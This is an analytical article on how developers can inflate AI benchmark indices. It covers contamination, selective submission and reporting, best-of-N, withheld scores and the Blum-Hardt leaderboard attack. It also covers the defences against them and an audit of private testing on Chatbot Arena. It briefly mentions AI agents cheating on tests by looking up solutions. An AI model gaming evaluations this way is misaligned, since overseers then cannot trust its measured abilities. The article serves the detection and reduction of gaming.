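# How AI developers can game benchmark-based progress indices, and how the gaming can be detected and reduced

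## Progress indices, test splits and the two ways to inflate a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. The tasks may be answering multiple-choice physics questions, fixing software bugs, or building a spreadsheet from a folder of business documents. The score is usually the percentage of tasks that the model completes correctly. A progress index combines the scores from many benchmarks into a single number, which readers take as a measure of how capable a model is and how fast AI is improving.

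Developers can raise their score on a progress index without building a better model, by influencing which results count or by training a model on the test material. How much they can inflate the score depends on who can see a benchmark's questions and who runs the test.

### Public and private questions

Anyone can download the public split of a benchmark, often with the answers. This lets other researchers repeat a test and find mistakes in it, but it also puts the questions on the internet, where developers gather much of their training text. The benchmark's makers keep the private split, or held-out split, from developers and use it only for scoring. Many benchmarks have both, so that developers can see from a public sample what kind of task to expect. Some makers publish the questions but keep the answers on a grading server that returns a score.

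Keeping questions private makes errors harder to find. FrontierMath is a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, runs models on it but shows their answers only for ten public questions. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* reports that the first version of FrontierMath had an error rate of 43% in the first three tiers and 40% in the hardest tier. Outside readers who could see only ten questions had little chance of noticing these errors.

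Even a private split can be partly exposed to a developer. To test a model that runs only on its developer's computers, an evaluator has to send the questions there, though without the answers, and trust that nobody keeps them for training.

### Who runs the test

Developers publish some scores themselves when they launch a model. Other scores come from index makers that run the tests themselves, or from leaderboards, which are public rankings maintained by the benchmark's creators or another outside group. The source matters because a score depends not only on the model but also on the harness, which is the software, prompts and tools used to run the model on the test.

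Two evaluators can report different scores for the same model on the same benchmark. Anthropic reported that the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet it released in October 2024 scored 65% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four answer options each. Epoch AI ran the same model 16 times and got an average of 55%, with a margin of 3 points. Epoch attributed the gap to differences in settings, which testers often do not publish. The gap does not prove gaming, but it shows that about ten points can depend on choices that a reader of the headline score cannot see. Small choices can also lower a score. Yi-34B-Chat scored 15% under Epoch's strict rule on answer format, below the 25% expected from random guessing.

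### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index: fixed weights

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, calculates its Intelligence Index as a weighted average. Version 5.0.1, from November 2026, combines nine evaluations in four categories weighted at 25% each. The weights below come from the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The last column is based on the company's *AI Model Evaluations*, which tags the benchmarks that have a private dataset, and on the methodology, which supplies the details.

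| Category | Benchmark | Tasks | Weight | What developers cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | 91 tasks in simulated business projects | 15% | The test set; a smaller example set is public |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | 657 workflows across simulated office software | 5% | The test set |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | 100 tasks on long professional documents | 5% | Nothing |
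| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 132 changes to open-source software | 15% | The test set |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 tasks on a computer's command line | 10% | Nothing |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 70 scientific research workflows | 15% | Nothing |
| Science | CritPt v2 (Hard Subset) | 40 research-level physics problems | 10% | The answers, and the list of which problems count |
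| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 3,000 factual questions | 15% | The test set; a sample is public |
| General | HLE-Diamond | 1,000 expert-level questions | 10% | Nothing |

The four benchmarks with private datasets carry 50% of the weight. CritPt is not tagged as private, but it is graded on an official server, and Artificial Analysis keeps its choice of 40 of the 70 problems private. Including CritPt brings the total to 60%, which matches the share of private test sets and hidden answers that the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* when version 5 launched in October 2026. Artificial Analysis had raised that share in steps during the year. Anyone can download the tasks that make up the other 40%.

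Most benchmarks enter the weighted average as percentages, so a gain of ten points on HLE-Diamond, which has a weight of 10%, adds one point to the index. AA-Omniscience contributes 10% for the share of correct answers and 5% for avoiding hallucinations, which are false answers given when the model could have declined to answer. The AA-Briefcase result is an Elo rating, a number computed from head-to-head comparisons as in chess. To convert it, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to the range 0 to 1, so a rating of 1,500 counts as 0.5. It freezes a model's rating when it adds the model to the index.

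Artificial Analysis runs the evaluations itself, with the same prompts and scoring criteria for every model, so a developer cannot leave a low score out of the average. The developer can still decide which model to release, when to release it, and what to train it on.

The benchmarks in the Intelligence Index change often. Between early September and late October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed GPQA Diamond, the older Humanity's Last Exam and four other evaluations, and by the end of November its *CritPt Benchmark* already referred to version 5.0.2 of the index. Such changes keep the tests hard enough for new models, but they prevent direct comparison with old ones. Globaia, which publishes a chart of AI progress, dropped the index in November 2026 because version 5 had re-scored only the newest models. It switched to an index that Epoch AI builds differently.

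### The Epoch Capabilities Index: fitted weights

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has no table of weights. Epoch collects whatever scores exist and fits a statistical model to them, borrowing from item response theory, a method that educational testers developed to compare students who sat different exams. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the equation:

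score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, the number Epoch publishes as the model's ECI. D is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale as C. The slope α, also a property of the benchmark, determines how quickly the expected score rises as a model's capability passes the benchmark's difficulty. Ho and colleagues relate the slope to how widely the tasks vary in difficulty. If all the tasks are about equally hard, a model that can do one can soon do most, so the slope is steep. σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of 50%.

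Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares, as an example, two benchmarks of the same difficulty (145.4). WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model with an ECI of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. To climb from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more ECI points on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. The slope therefore affects a benchmark's leverage, which is how far the index moves when the score on that benchmark changes by a given amount.

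The fit estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the models' scores. If several models are tested on two benchmarks and all do worse on the second, the fit places the second higher on the scale. A new model tested only on the second can then be compared with models tested only on the first. Ho and colleagues estimated all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from 1,324 scores, using least squares, which minimizes the total squared error. Epoch has since switched to a Bayesian fit, which gives a range of plausible values for each model, and it reports the average of that range with a 90% interval. The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, so Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

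The index has grown quickly. The 2025 paper used 38 benchmarks and 179 models, and in June 2026 Epoch AI's *Overview* gave 41 benchmarks. By September 2026 the count was 59 benchmarks, with published values for 264 models. Epoch runs 13 of the 59 itself, takes 32 from outside leaderboards and relies on developers' own reports for 14, mostly older tests such as MMLU and GSM8K. (Google DeepMind funded the 2025 paper and two of its researchers co-wrote it, but Epoch holds full rights over the index.)

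Two of Epoch's rules bear directly on gaming. The first sets a minimum number of scores. Ho and colleagues dropped every model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. By December 2026 Epoch had tightened the rule to require at least four scores between 0.1 and 0.9, because scores close to the floor or the ceiling are weak evidence of capability. A model that qualifies keeps all its scores, including the extreme ones. The second rule is that a qualifying model's missing scores do not count as zeros.

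The other rule concerns models that evaluators have tested in several settings, such as with different amounts of computation for reasoning. For each benchmark, Epoch AI takes the highest score among results with the same model name and release date, to capture the best that the model can do. But any test score is partly luck, so a model with results in six settings has more chances of a lucky high score than a model with results in two.

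The method assumes that one number can describe a model. Ho and colleagues concede that this is not strictly true and defend it as the simplest place to start. The assumption has decent support. Epoch AI compared the rankings that 17 benchmarks produce and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But Claude models scored higher than the fit predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and lower on GeoBench, which uses images. Ho and colleagues read this as weak evidence that Anthropic optimises more heavily for code. A developer who had gamed a coding benchmark would leave a similar pattern, with one score well above what the others predict, so the pattern alone is not enough to distinguish gaming from specialisation.

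Artificial Analysis also launched an index of this type, the Progress Index v1, alongside version 5 of its Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis' *Indexes* describes the Progress Index as a scale built with item response theory for comparing models released years apart. According to IT之家, its design draws on the ECI.

### Goodhart's law and the race for first place

Goodhart's law is that a measure becomes less reliable once people are rewarded for raising it. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in 1975. An AI benchmark score is informative as long as developers usually raise it by building more capable models. Once the score itself brings rewards, developers have reason to look for easier ways to raise it, and the score begins to track capability less closely.

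The race between developers is very close, which increases the reward for inflating a score. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports an analysis by Jaeho Lee of Epoch AI, who found that the lead on the ECI had changed hands 17 times since February 2024. The median stay at the top was about seven weeks. When Artificial Analysis published version 4.3 of its index in September 2026, the top six models scored 53, 53, 51, 50, 48 and 47. With gaps that small, inflating a score by two or three points can decide which company can claim the leading model.

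Both index makers acknowledge the problem. Artificial Analysis (2026) said in September that it was adding private test sets "to prevent gaming". Epoch AI says in its *FAQ* that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, and that the ECI then overestimates some models. In another account of the index, it reports some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, optimise more aggressively. If so, the index would understate the gap between open-weight and closed models.

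### Choosing which results count

Selective submission means having several versions of a model scored and keeping only the favourable results. In the simplest form, called best-of-N, the developer tests N versions and keeps the highest score. Suppose a company tests five equally capable versions, and the chance error in each score follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of about two points. The highest of the five scores will then be, on average, a little over two points above the versions' true level.

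Epoch's rule of taking the highest score across settings also favors lucky results, but Epoch publishes the rule and applies it to every developer. In selective submission, the developer chooses which result to submit, and readers may never learn how many versions there were.

Selective reporting means publishing only the benchmarks, settings or comparisons that favour a model. A developer can do this even if it has only one model and every score it publishes is accurate. It might leave out benchmarks on which a competitor did better, or give its own model more attempts per question than the competitor's. An index is hard to influence in this way if its maintainers use fixed weights and run every test themselves. The ECI is more exposed because its maintainers use whatever scores they can find.

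Epoch AI accepts that developers may cherry-pick the results they report, but says that it also uses its own runs and independent leaderboards, which publish both good and bad results. This defence is fairly strong for recent models, because the benchmarks that depend on developers' reports are mostly old ones that are easy for new models. It is weaker where a leaderboard ranks results submitted by developers, because Epoch then depends on the benchmark's creators to check them.

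### Training on the test

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. It can be deliberate or accidental. Developers train on large collections of web pages, where a public benchmark can turn up as the original file, a copy in a software project or a forum thread discussing the answers. A model that has seen the answer can repeat it without being able to solve the problem. Epoch AI guards against leaks from its own website by putting its records of how models answered behind a CAPTCHA, a test that blocks automated visitors. A high score does not show whether contamination occurred or whether anyone intended it.

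Training on the test task means training on data that resembles a benchmark's tasks without containing its questions. Epoch advises caution in reading scores on MATH Level 5, a set of competition mathematics problems, because developers have tuned many models on mathematical material that may overlap with it. Epoch discusses training on exact questions and training on similar ones as one problem of contamination and leakage. Separating them is useful because they call for different remedies, and because people disagree much more about whether training on similar questions is wrong.

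Few people would object to a company training a model on programming exercises to make it better at programming. Such training becomes objectionable when it fits a benchmark's particular format so closely that the score rises more than the ability does. Evaluators can judge whether this has happened by measuring how much of the gain carries over to tasks that look different. Even honest training of this kind can distort a comparison if one developer has trained its model heavily on a type of task and another has not.

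All of these are actions by developers, as distinct from cheating by an AI agent during a test, such as looking up the solution (which earns a zero on FrontierCode).

A private split protects well against contamination as long as its questions stay private, but it protects much less against training on the test task. Zapier, the software company behind AutomationBench, has published the benchmark's code, while Artificial Analysis scores models on 657 tasks that Zapier holds back. A developer can study the public material, write thousands of similar office workflows and train on those without seeing any of the private tasks.

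## How far one inflated or withheld score moves an index

A developer's gain from an inflated score depends on how the index combines its benchmarks. If the weights are fixed, the gain is the number of points added to the score times the benchmark's weight. If the weights are fitted, as in the ECI, the gain also depends on the model's other scores.

### Ten extra points under fixed weights

A benchmark score moves the Intelligence Index in proportion to the benchmark's weight. Ten extra points on HLE-Diamond add 1.0 index point whether the model started at 20% or at 80%. On AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis converts 100 extra Elo points into five points out of 100, which add 0.75 index points at the benchmark's 15% weight. On the usual Elo scale, a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of its head-to-head comparisons. AI judges compare the submissions on analysis and presentation, so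 a developer could gain that lead with better work, or partly by training the model to write and format documents as the judges prefer.

The number of tasks a model would have to memorise to raise the index by a given amount depends on a benchmark's size as well as its weight. Some heavily weighted benchmarks are small, so each task counts for a lot. The table covers the four benchmarks in version 5.0.1 whose tasks anyone can download, and its figures hold if the model solves the extra task in every repeat.

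| Benchmark | Tasks | Weight | Index points per extra task solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 70 | 15% | 0.21 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 10% | 0.15 |
| GDP.pdf | 100 | 5% | 0.05 |
| HLE-Diamond | 1,000 | 10% | 0.01 |

A model would gain 2.1 index points by memorising solutions to ten Terminal-Bench-Science tasks that it would otherwise fail. In September 2026, two points separated first place from third. Gaining the same 2.1 index points through HLE-Diamond would take 214 memorised answers. A developer could also add 2.0 index points by raising the model's score on each of the four public benchmarks by five points, without any single score looking odd.

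Because the weights are public, a developer can work out where an extra point pays best. (Economists have modelled what changes when the index maker hides them.)

### Ten extra points in the ECI

One score's effect on the ECI can be derived by holding every benchmark's difficulty and slope fixed and fitting only one model's capability, C. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes separate indices for mathematics and software engineering that work this way and use the least-squares method of the 2025 paper.

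Write s_j for the model's score on benchmark j, and p_j for the score that the formula predicts, σ(α_j(C − D_j)). The fit picks the C that makes the sum of the squared gaps, (s_j − p_j)², as small as possible. The prediction for benchmark j rises with C at the rate

g_j = α_j p_j (1 − p_j)

which is the steepness of the S-curve at the model's position. At the best C, the derivative of the sum is zero:

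Σ g_j (s_j − p_j) = 0

So the scores above prediction balance the scores below it, and each gap counts in proportion to its g. Now raise the score on one benchmark, b, by a small amount Δs. The left side grows by g_b Δs, and C has to rise until the balance returns. A rise of ΔC lifts each prediction by g_j ΔC, which lowers the left side by ΔC times the sum of the squared g's. Therefore

ΔC ≈ Δs × g_b / Σ g_j²

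The approximation holds for small changes and for scores fairly close to their predictions. It ignores regularisation, a small penalty on large parameter values that helps the fit converge. For an index of the ECI's present size, Epoch AI's formula gives the penalty a coefficient of about 0.0003, which is too small to matter here.

If a model has scores on four benchmarks, each with a slope of 2 and a predicted score of 50%, then each g is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. The four squares add up to 1, so the leverage is 0.5. Ten extra points (0.10) on one benchmark raise C by 0.05. Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved by 0.55 units a year, so this increase equals about a month of progress.

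The published ECI stretches that scale, so a slope of 2 on the original scale becomes close to 0.08, the slope of WeirdML. The same ten points then correspond to 1.25 ECI points. Epoch AI estimates that the best models' scores have risen by 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, so this is again about a month of progress. The next table applies the formula to other cases, using the slopes of WeirdML (0.08) and ARC-AGI (0.21). Scores are 50% unless the table gives another value.

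| The model's benchmarks | Where the ten extra points fall | Rise in ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Four with slope 0.08 | Any one of them | 1.25 |
| Ten with slope 0.08 | Any one of them | 0.50 |
| Three with slope 0.08, one with slope 0.21 | The steep one | 1.33 |
| Three with slope 0.08, one with slope 0.21 | One of the shallow ones | 0.51 |
| Four with slope 0.08, one of them at 90% | The one at 90% | 0.58 |

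Across a single model's benchmarks, leverage is proportional to g, so it is greatest where the curve is steep and the score is in the middle of its range. Steep benchmarks also constrain the estimate of the model's capability more tightly, so they do not necessarily make an index easier to game overall. If every slope in the first row were twice as large, the ten points would have half the effect.

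The number of scores a model has matters at least as much as the slope. Ho and colleagues had an average of about seven scores per model, and with that many, the ten points would change a model's ECI by roughly 0.7 points. When they lowered the minimum number of scores, more models got implausibly high or low capability estimates, as one would expect if single scores had too much weight.

These amounts are small compared with the uncertainty in the index, but not compared with the gaps between competitors. In Epoch AI's list from September 2026, Claude Fable 5 stood at 162.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.7, each with a 90% interval about six points wide. Ten points on one of four benchmarks would be enough to reverse that order, though the overlapping intervals already made it uncertain.

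Adding benchmarks dilutes the effect of one inflated score, but it does not help against a developer who inflates all of them. If every score rises by ten points, the ECI rises by about five points whether the model has four scores or forty, because each benchmark implies the same higher capability.

### Why the current ECI reacts differently near the ceiling

It makes sense that a score of 90% has low leverage. Near the ceiling the curve is almost flat, so a wide range of capabilities fits the same score, and the score has little effect on a least-squares fit. The essay *A benchmark is a sensor* explains this with a toy model of the ECI, dividing the typical scatter of a benchmark's scores by the steepness of the curve to get the margin of error in ECI points. A score of 50% on the private questions of FrontierMath's hardest tier implies an ECI of 161.6, give or take 0.75, while a score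 of 95% implies 176, give or take 4.

The toy model assumes that scores scatter equally at every level, and the essay concedes that this fails near 0% and 100%, where they scatter less. Epoch AI now builds the smaller scatter into the general ECI. Its Bayesian fit assumes a standard deviation of 2σ_b√(p(1 − p)) around the predicted score, where σ_b is a noise level that the fit estimates for each benchmark (not the logistic function σ). Applying the same first-order reasoning to this version, and weighting each gap by the inverse of its variance, gives

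ΔC ≈ Δs × (α_b / σ_b²) / Σ (α_j² p_j (1 − p_j) / σ_j²)

The numerator no longer contains the inflated benchmark's p, so for two benchmarks with the same slope and noise, an extra point at 95% moves the model's estimated capability as much as an extra point at 50%. Under least squares, it has about a fifth of the effect. The first row of the table does not change, since all four of its benchmarks are alike. But under the current method, inflating a nearly perfect score raises the estimate more than the least-squares formula predicts, and inflating a score on a noisy benchmark raises it less.

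A full fit also changes the difficulty estimates. If one model's score on a benchmark rises, the benchmark's estimated difficulty falls slightly, and so do the estimates for other models tested on it. Epoch AI notes that a model's value can shift even when none of its own scores has changed. The effect on other models is small when many models have been tested on the benchmark.

### Withheld scores and split benchmarks

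A developer can get the same result by leaving a score out. Suppose a model has five scores, on benchmarks like those in the first row, and one score lies ten points below its prediction. Before the omission, that gap balances the other four. Without it, the other four scores lie above their predictions on balance, and C rises by

ΔC ≈ g_b (p_b − s_b) / Σ g_j²

where the sum now covers only the four remaining benchmarks. The result is 1.25 ECI points, the same as for adding ten points to one of four scores. Because of Epoch AI's four-score minimum, the developer could not repeat the trick with a second mid-range score without dropping out of the index.

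Withholding a score raises a model's index value only if the score is below what the fit predicts for that model. A score of 15% on a very hard benchmark raises the index value if the fit predicts 8%, so the developer would lose by hiding it. Developers can easily work out which scores to withhold, because Epoch publishes its code and the fitted curve of each benchmark. But they can't withhold a score where Epoch or an outside leaderboard tests the model.

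Omitting scores seems to affect the trend less than it affects a single model's position. Ho and colleagues dropped random sets of benchmarks 100 times and re-estimated the pace of progress each time. The median estimate was 0.54 units a year, compared with 0.55 with all benchmarks, and 95% of the estimates lay between 0.43 and 0.64. But developers do not withhold scores at random, so this test is weak evidence about the effect of selective reporting.

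How far an inflated score moves the index also depends on the list of benchmarks. Ho and colleagues point out that arbitrarily splitting one benchmark into two of similar difficulty doubles its weight in the fit, even though the questions are the same. In the four-benchmark example, inflating the benchmark by ten points before the split gains a developer 1.25 ECI points. After the split, inflating both halves by ten points gains 2.0. The split less than doubles the gain because it also increases the total weight, but the ratio approaches two as the number of benchmarks increases.

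Developers do not choose the benchmarks on Epoch AI's list, so they cannot split one in two themselves, but they can exploit overlap between benchmarks already there. Two sets of competition mathematics problems behave partly like one benchmark split in two, and training aimed at such problems raises both scores. Epoch removes the most obvious kind of duplicate. When a model has scores on both the original and corrected versions of FrontierMath, Epoch uses only the corrected score in the fit.

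### The best of N versions

If N versions of a model are equally good and their scores differ only by luck, following a bell curve, the highest score will on average exceed the true level by a multiple of the standard deviation that depends only on N.

| Versions tested | Expected lead of the highest score, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 27 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

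Meta tested 27 variants privately on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard built on users' votes, before it released Llama 4. Most of the benefit of testing more versions comes from the first ten, which gain 1.54 standard deviations over a single version. The next 90 add less than one standard deviation more.

Real versions differ in quality, so the winner's lead comes partly from being a better model and partly from luck. If τ is the standard deviation of the versions' true levels and σ is that of the luck in each score, the winner's expected lead over the average version is the multiple from the table times √(τ² + σ²). On average, a share σ²/(τ² + σ²) of this lead is luck and disappears in a retest, while the rest remains. With ten versions, a τ of one point and a σ of two points, the expected lead is 3.4 points, of which 2.8 are luck. If the two values are swapped, the lead is the same but only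 0.7 points of it are luck.

The lasting part of the gain is ordinary product development, as long as the company releases the winning version. It still distorts comparisons with developers that could submit only once or did not know they could submit more.

How much disappears also depends on how the retest works. Models choose their words partly at random, so two runs on the same questions give different scores. Averaging several runs reduces this variation, and the 16 runs that Epoch AI typically makes on GPQA Diamond cut it to a quarter. A version can also score higher because the test happens to contain more questions it can answer, and only a retest on new questions removes that advantage. For a model at 50%, the standard deviation from the choice of questions is about 1.6 points on a test of 1,000 questions, such as HLE-Diamond, and about 8 points on a test of 40, such as the Hard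 Subset of CritPt. Versions of one model tend to get the same questions right and wrong, so the choice of questions affects the gap between their scores by less than these figures.

A developer gains less by choosing the version with the best index score than by choosing the best result on each benchmark. Suppose luck shifts each of the nine results in the Intelligence Index independently, with a standard deviation of two points. Much of this luck averages out, so the index has a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, and the best of ten equally capable versions scores about 1.1 points above their average. If the developer could take the best of ten results on every benchmark separately, it would gain 3.1 points. An index maker prevents this by requiring all the scores to come from one version.

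The ECI's rule of taking the highest score across settings has a similar effect. With six settings and two points of random variation, the rule can raise every score by as much as 2.5 points, or about 1.3 ECI points for benchmarks like those in the first row. Adding more benchmarks would not dilute the effect, because the rule raises all the scores together. The true figure is probably lower, because settings that allow more reasoning usually do perform better, so the highest score mostly comes from the same one or two settings.

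### Learning a hidden test from its scores

So far we have assumed that the developer prepares all its versions before seeing any scores. A developer that uses each score to design its next submission can inflate its result more, because every score gives it a little information about the hidden answers.

Researchers studied this problem in machine learning competitions, years before language model benchmarks mattered commercially. On Kaggle, a platform for such competitions, contestants download the test items without the answers and submit lists of predictions. A public leaderboard shows each team's score on one part of the test, and the host uses the other part for the final ranking. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, described how a contestant who knows nothing about the subject can climb the public leaderboard. In the simplest case every answer is yes or no, and the attack has three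 steps:

1. Submit many lists of random answers and note the scores.
2. Keep the lists that scored at least 50%.
3. For each question, submit the answer that most of the kept lists gave.

A random list of answers that scores above 50% agrees with the hidden answers only slightly more often than chance, so it is nearly worthless alone. A majority vote across many such lists is more accurate, because their unrelated mistakes tend to cancel out while their slight agreement with the hidden answers accumulates.

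Blum and Hardt proved that the contestant's advantage grows at least in proportion to √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n the number of hidden answers. They also simulated the attack on a test with 12,000 answers, 4,000 of which determined the public leaderboard. The final submission scored far above its true level on the leaderboard but no better than chance on the other 8,000 answers. By a rough calculation, a vote built from 1,000 random lists should score about 61% on 4,000 hidden answers, while the best single list would score under 53%.

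The error grows far more slowly when a developer fixes the versions in advance. Blum and Hardt start from a standard inequality which implies, with 95% confidence, that ten such versions will all score within 5.5 points of their true levels on a 1,000-question test. For 1,000 versions, the margin widens only to 7.3 points. The danger in repeated submission therefore comes more from using earlier scores to shape later versions than from the number of attempts.

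As defences, Kaggle limited how often teams could submit and rounded scores to five decimal places. The proof covers any rounding finer than about 1/√n, where n is the number of answers, which is 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 answers.

The attack applies most directly to AI benchmarks whose makers publish the questions and keep the answers on a grading server. It works best on yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions, because a random guess at an open-ended problem, such as one in research-level physics, is almost never right. If a server returned exact scores for such problems, a developer could still check candidate answers by changing one at a time and watching the total. When the questions are private too, a developer can only submit whole models. Each attempt requires far more resources than a random list of answers and reveals less, but a developer that keeps the changes that raise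 its score is still fitting its model to those particular questions.

### The Ladder mechanism

Blum and Hardt proposed the Ladder mechanism, which limits what a leaderboard reveals. A team sees a new score only if its submission beats its previous best by a set margin. Otherwise the leaderboard repeats the old score. The host rounds each new score to a multiple of the margin.

A random list rarely clears the margin, so in most rounds the attacker learns only that the submission was not a clear improvement. Errors lie between 0 and 1, so with a margin of 0.01 a team can improve at most about 100 times, however often it submits. This limits how many different sequences of feedback the leaderboard can produce, which makes it unlikely that any of them leads to a badly misleading score. With a suitable margin, the error stays on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). This depends on the number of submissions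 only through its logarithm, whereas the attack on the ordinary leaderboard depended on its square root. Blum and Hardt also proved that some distortion remains under any design, because the worst-case error is always at least on the order of √(log(k)/n).

A host may not know in advance which margin to set. In a second version of the mechanism, the host compares the new submission with the previous best question by question and requires an improvement of more than s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of questions. The simulated attack, adapted to this version, gained only about as much as the best of k random lists would gain by chance. Blum and Hardt call the test a heuristic because it does not correct for the many comparisons in a long competition.

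The mechanism would keep many real improvements on small benchmarks from being reported. If two versions of a model differ on a fifth of the questions, the required improvement is about 1.4 points on a test of 1,000 questions but more than 5 points on a test of 70.

It also depends on knowing who is submitting, because a team with several accounts can collect feedback through all of them. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that to keep the error within ε when one participant holds M accounts, the host needs on the order of M/ε³ hidden answers, ignoring logarithmic factors. Ten accounts therefore require about ten times as much test data as one. Blum and Hardt suggest running one copy of the mechanism for each rank on the leaderboard, instead of one for each team, so that it no longer matters who owns which account.

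### From possible gains to actual conduct

An attack that works in theory may still be rare in practice. Blum and Hardt also replayed a real Kaggle competition on predicting photo quality, with 1,785 submissions from 200 teams, and found little overfitting. The top 50 submissions did slightly worse on the public leaderboard than in the final ranking, the opposite of what gaming would produce, and the difference could have been due to chance. Replacing Kaggle's leaderboard with the Ladder changed only a few neighbouring places in the top ten. Blum and Hardt suggest that contestants who only check whether a new submission clearly beats their last one are in effect applying the Ladder to themselves.

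That was one competition among people predicting photo ratings, and AI companies have more money at stake. Formulas can't show whether these companies behave differently, because ten extra points raise an index by the same amount whether they come from leaked answers, a lucky run or a better model. To estimate how much gaming occurs, an outsider would need to know how many versions a developer tested and which results it withheld. Usually only the developer and the leaderboard operator have those records.

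## An audit of selective submission on Chatbot Arena

In early 2025, Singh, Nan and colleagues found a way to count the unreleased model versions on Chatbot Arena. They concluded in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that a few large companies were testing many versions privately and could choose which result to make public. The site's operators, who have since renamed it LMArena and then Arena, disputed much of the analysis. Chatbot Arena is not among the nine benchmarks in the Intelligence Index, but the dispute made private testing publicly known.

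### From votes to ratings

A visitor to the Arena types a prompt, gets answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better answer or declares a tie. The operators call each contest a battle. Researchers from UC Berkeley and other universities launched the site in May 2023, and it had collected more than three million votes by the time of the audit.

Simply counting wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. The Arena instead fits the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for ranking players who have not all met each other. Each model i has a strength β_i, and the probability that a user prefers model i to model j is

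P(i beats j) = 1/(1 + e^(β_j − β_i))

The fit finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. The Arena then stretches them to an Elo-like scale.

For a model that wins about half its battles, luck in the voting gives its rating a standard deviation of roughly 11 points after 1,000 votes and about 6 after 3,000.

### How private testing worked

LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* allowed a developer to enter an unreleased model under a code name, and users voted on it like any other. Once the rating had settled, LMArena sent the result to the developer privately, with a sample of up to 20% of the votes, and removed the model from the site. The developer could withdraw it earlier. Only models available to the public could appear on the leaderboard. A developer could therefore test several variants and release the one that users liked best, without any public record of the others.

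Singh and colleagues call this an unstated policy. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* counters that the rules for testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024. Both have a point. The rules were public, but LMArena did not promise to state explicitly that developers could test multiple variants until it replied to the audit.

Singh and colleagues also disagree with LMArena about who could use private testing. They found no private models from academic labs and inferred that only some developers knew they could submit several. LMArena answered that any developer may submit as many variants as the site has capacity for, and that large companies submit more because they build more models. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI.

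Several of the auditors work at Cohere, an AI company that competes with the developers the audit criticises. They disclose this and explain that their experience with the Arena prompted the study. After submitting a model in 2024, they noticed that the Arena was showing it to users less often than proprietary models. They asked the operators about this in November and learned that some developers were testing several variants privately.

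### Counting the hidden variants

Singh and colleagues assembled records of about two million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers. The Arena removes private battles from the data it releases, so these records could not show how many variants a company had tested. To find out, the researchers used a script to collect 5,864 battles from the site between January and March 2025, about 150 a day. In most of them, the script asked both models for their identity and who had trained them, then voted for a tie. The Arena discards votes from conversations in which a model reveals its identity, so the script should not have affected the ratings.

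On the main leaderboard, the researchers attributed 27 private variants to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. OpenAI and Nvidia had two each, and Alibaba, Reka, StepFun and xAI had one each. Cohere had four, which the researchers had submitted for the study. They found another 16 Meta variants on the separate leaderboard for models that can read images, which brought Meta's total to 43. In one place they date Meta's 27 tests to March alone, but their appendix shows two of them in battles in February.

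Asking a model who made it is an imperfect way to identify its developer. Several systems built by LMArena answered that they were ChatGPT, and the researchers had to identify them by their code names. Another company's model built on Meta's openly available Llama might also name Meta as its maker. Fourteen more private models gave no answer that identified a developer. The figure of 27 is still fairly credible, because LMArena knows who submitted each model and did not dispute the number.

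The script also probably missed few Meta variants on the main leaderboard. Most of the 27 identified themselves many times, while two did so only once and two only twice. Ecologists use such rare sightings to estimate how many species a survey has missed, and their standard formula would add about one variant to Meta's count.

The sample covers only the three months before the launch of Llama 4, and Singh and colleagues accept that they may have undercounted companies that were not about to launch a model. They suspect the practice began before this period, because Google took first place on 14 November 2024, lost it to OpenAI on 20 November and regained it with another model a day later. They doubt that a company could do this without testing several variants at once. That is plausible, but the dates alone do not show how many variants Google tested.

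### How much the variants could gain

The audit could count private variants but not see their ratings, so Singh and colleagues estimated the benefit by simulation. They created a family of variants with an average rating of 1,200, simulated battles for them, and recorded the highest rating as the number of variants rose to 50. The best of 20 variants came out about 50 points above a single submission. (A summary box in the paper still gives a gain of 100 points from ten variants, apparently left over from an earlier version.)

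The size of this gain depends on how much the variants' scores differ, which the researchers had to assume. Under the best-of-N formula, a 50-point gain from 20 variants implies a standard deviation of about 27 points. Luck in the voting alone would produce a standard deviation of about 6 points if each variant had 3,000 votes. About 47 of the 50 points would then come from choosing a variant that users really prefer, and about 3 from luck.

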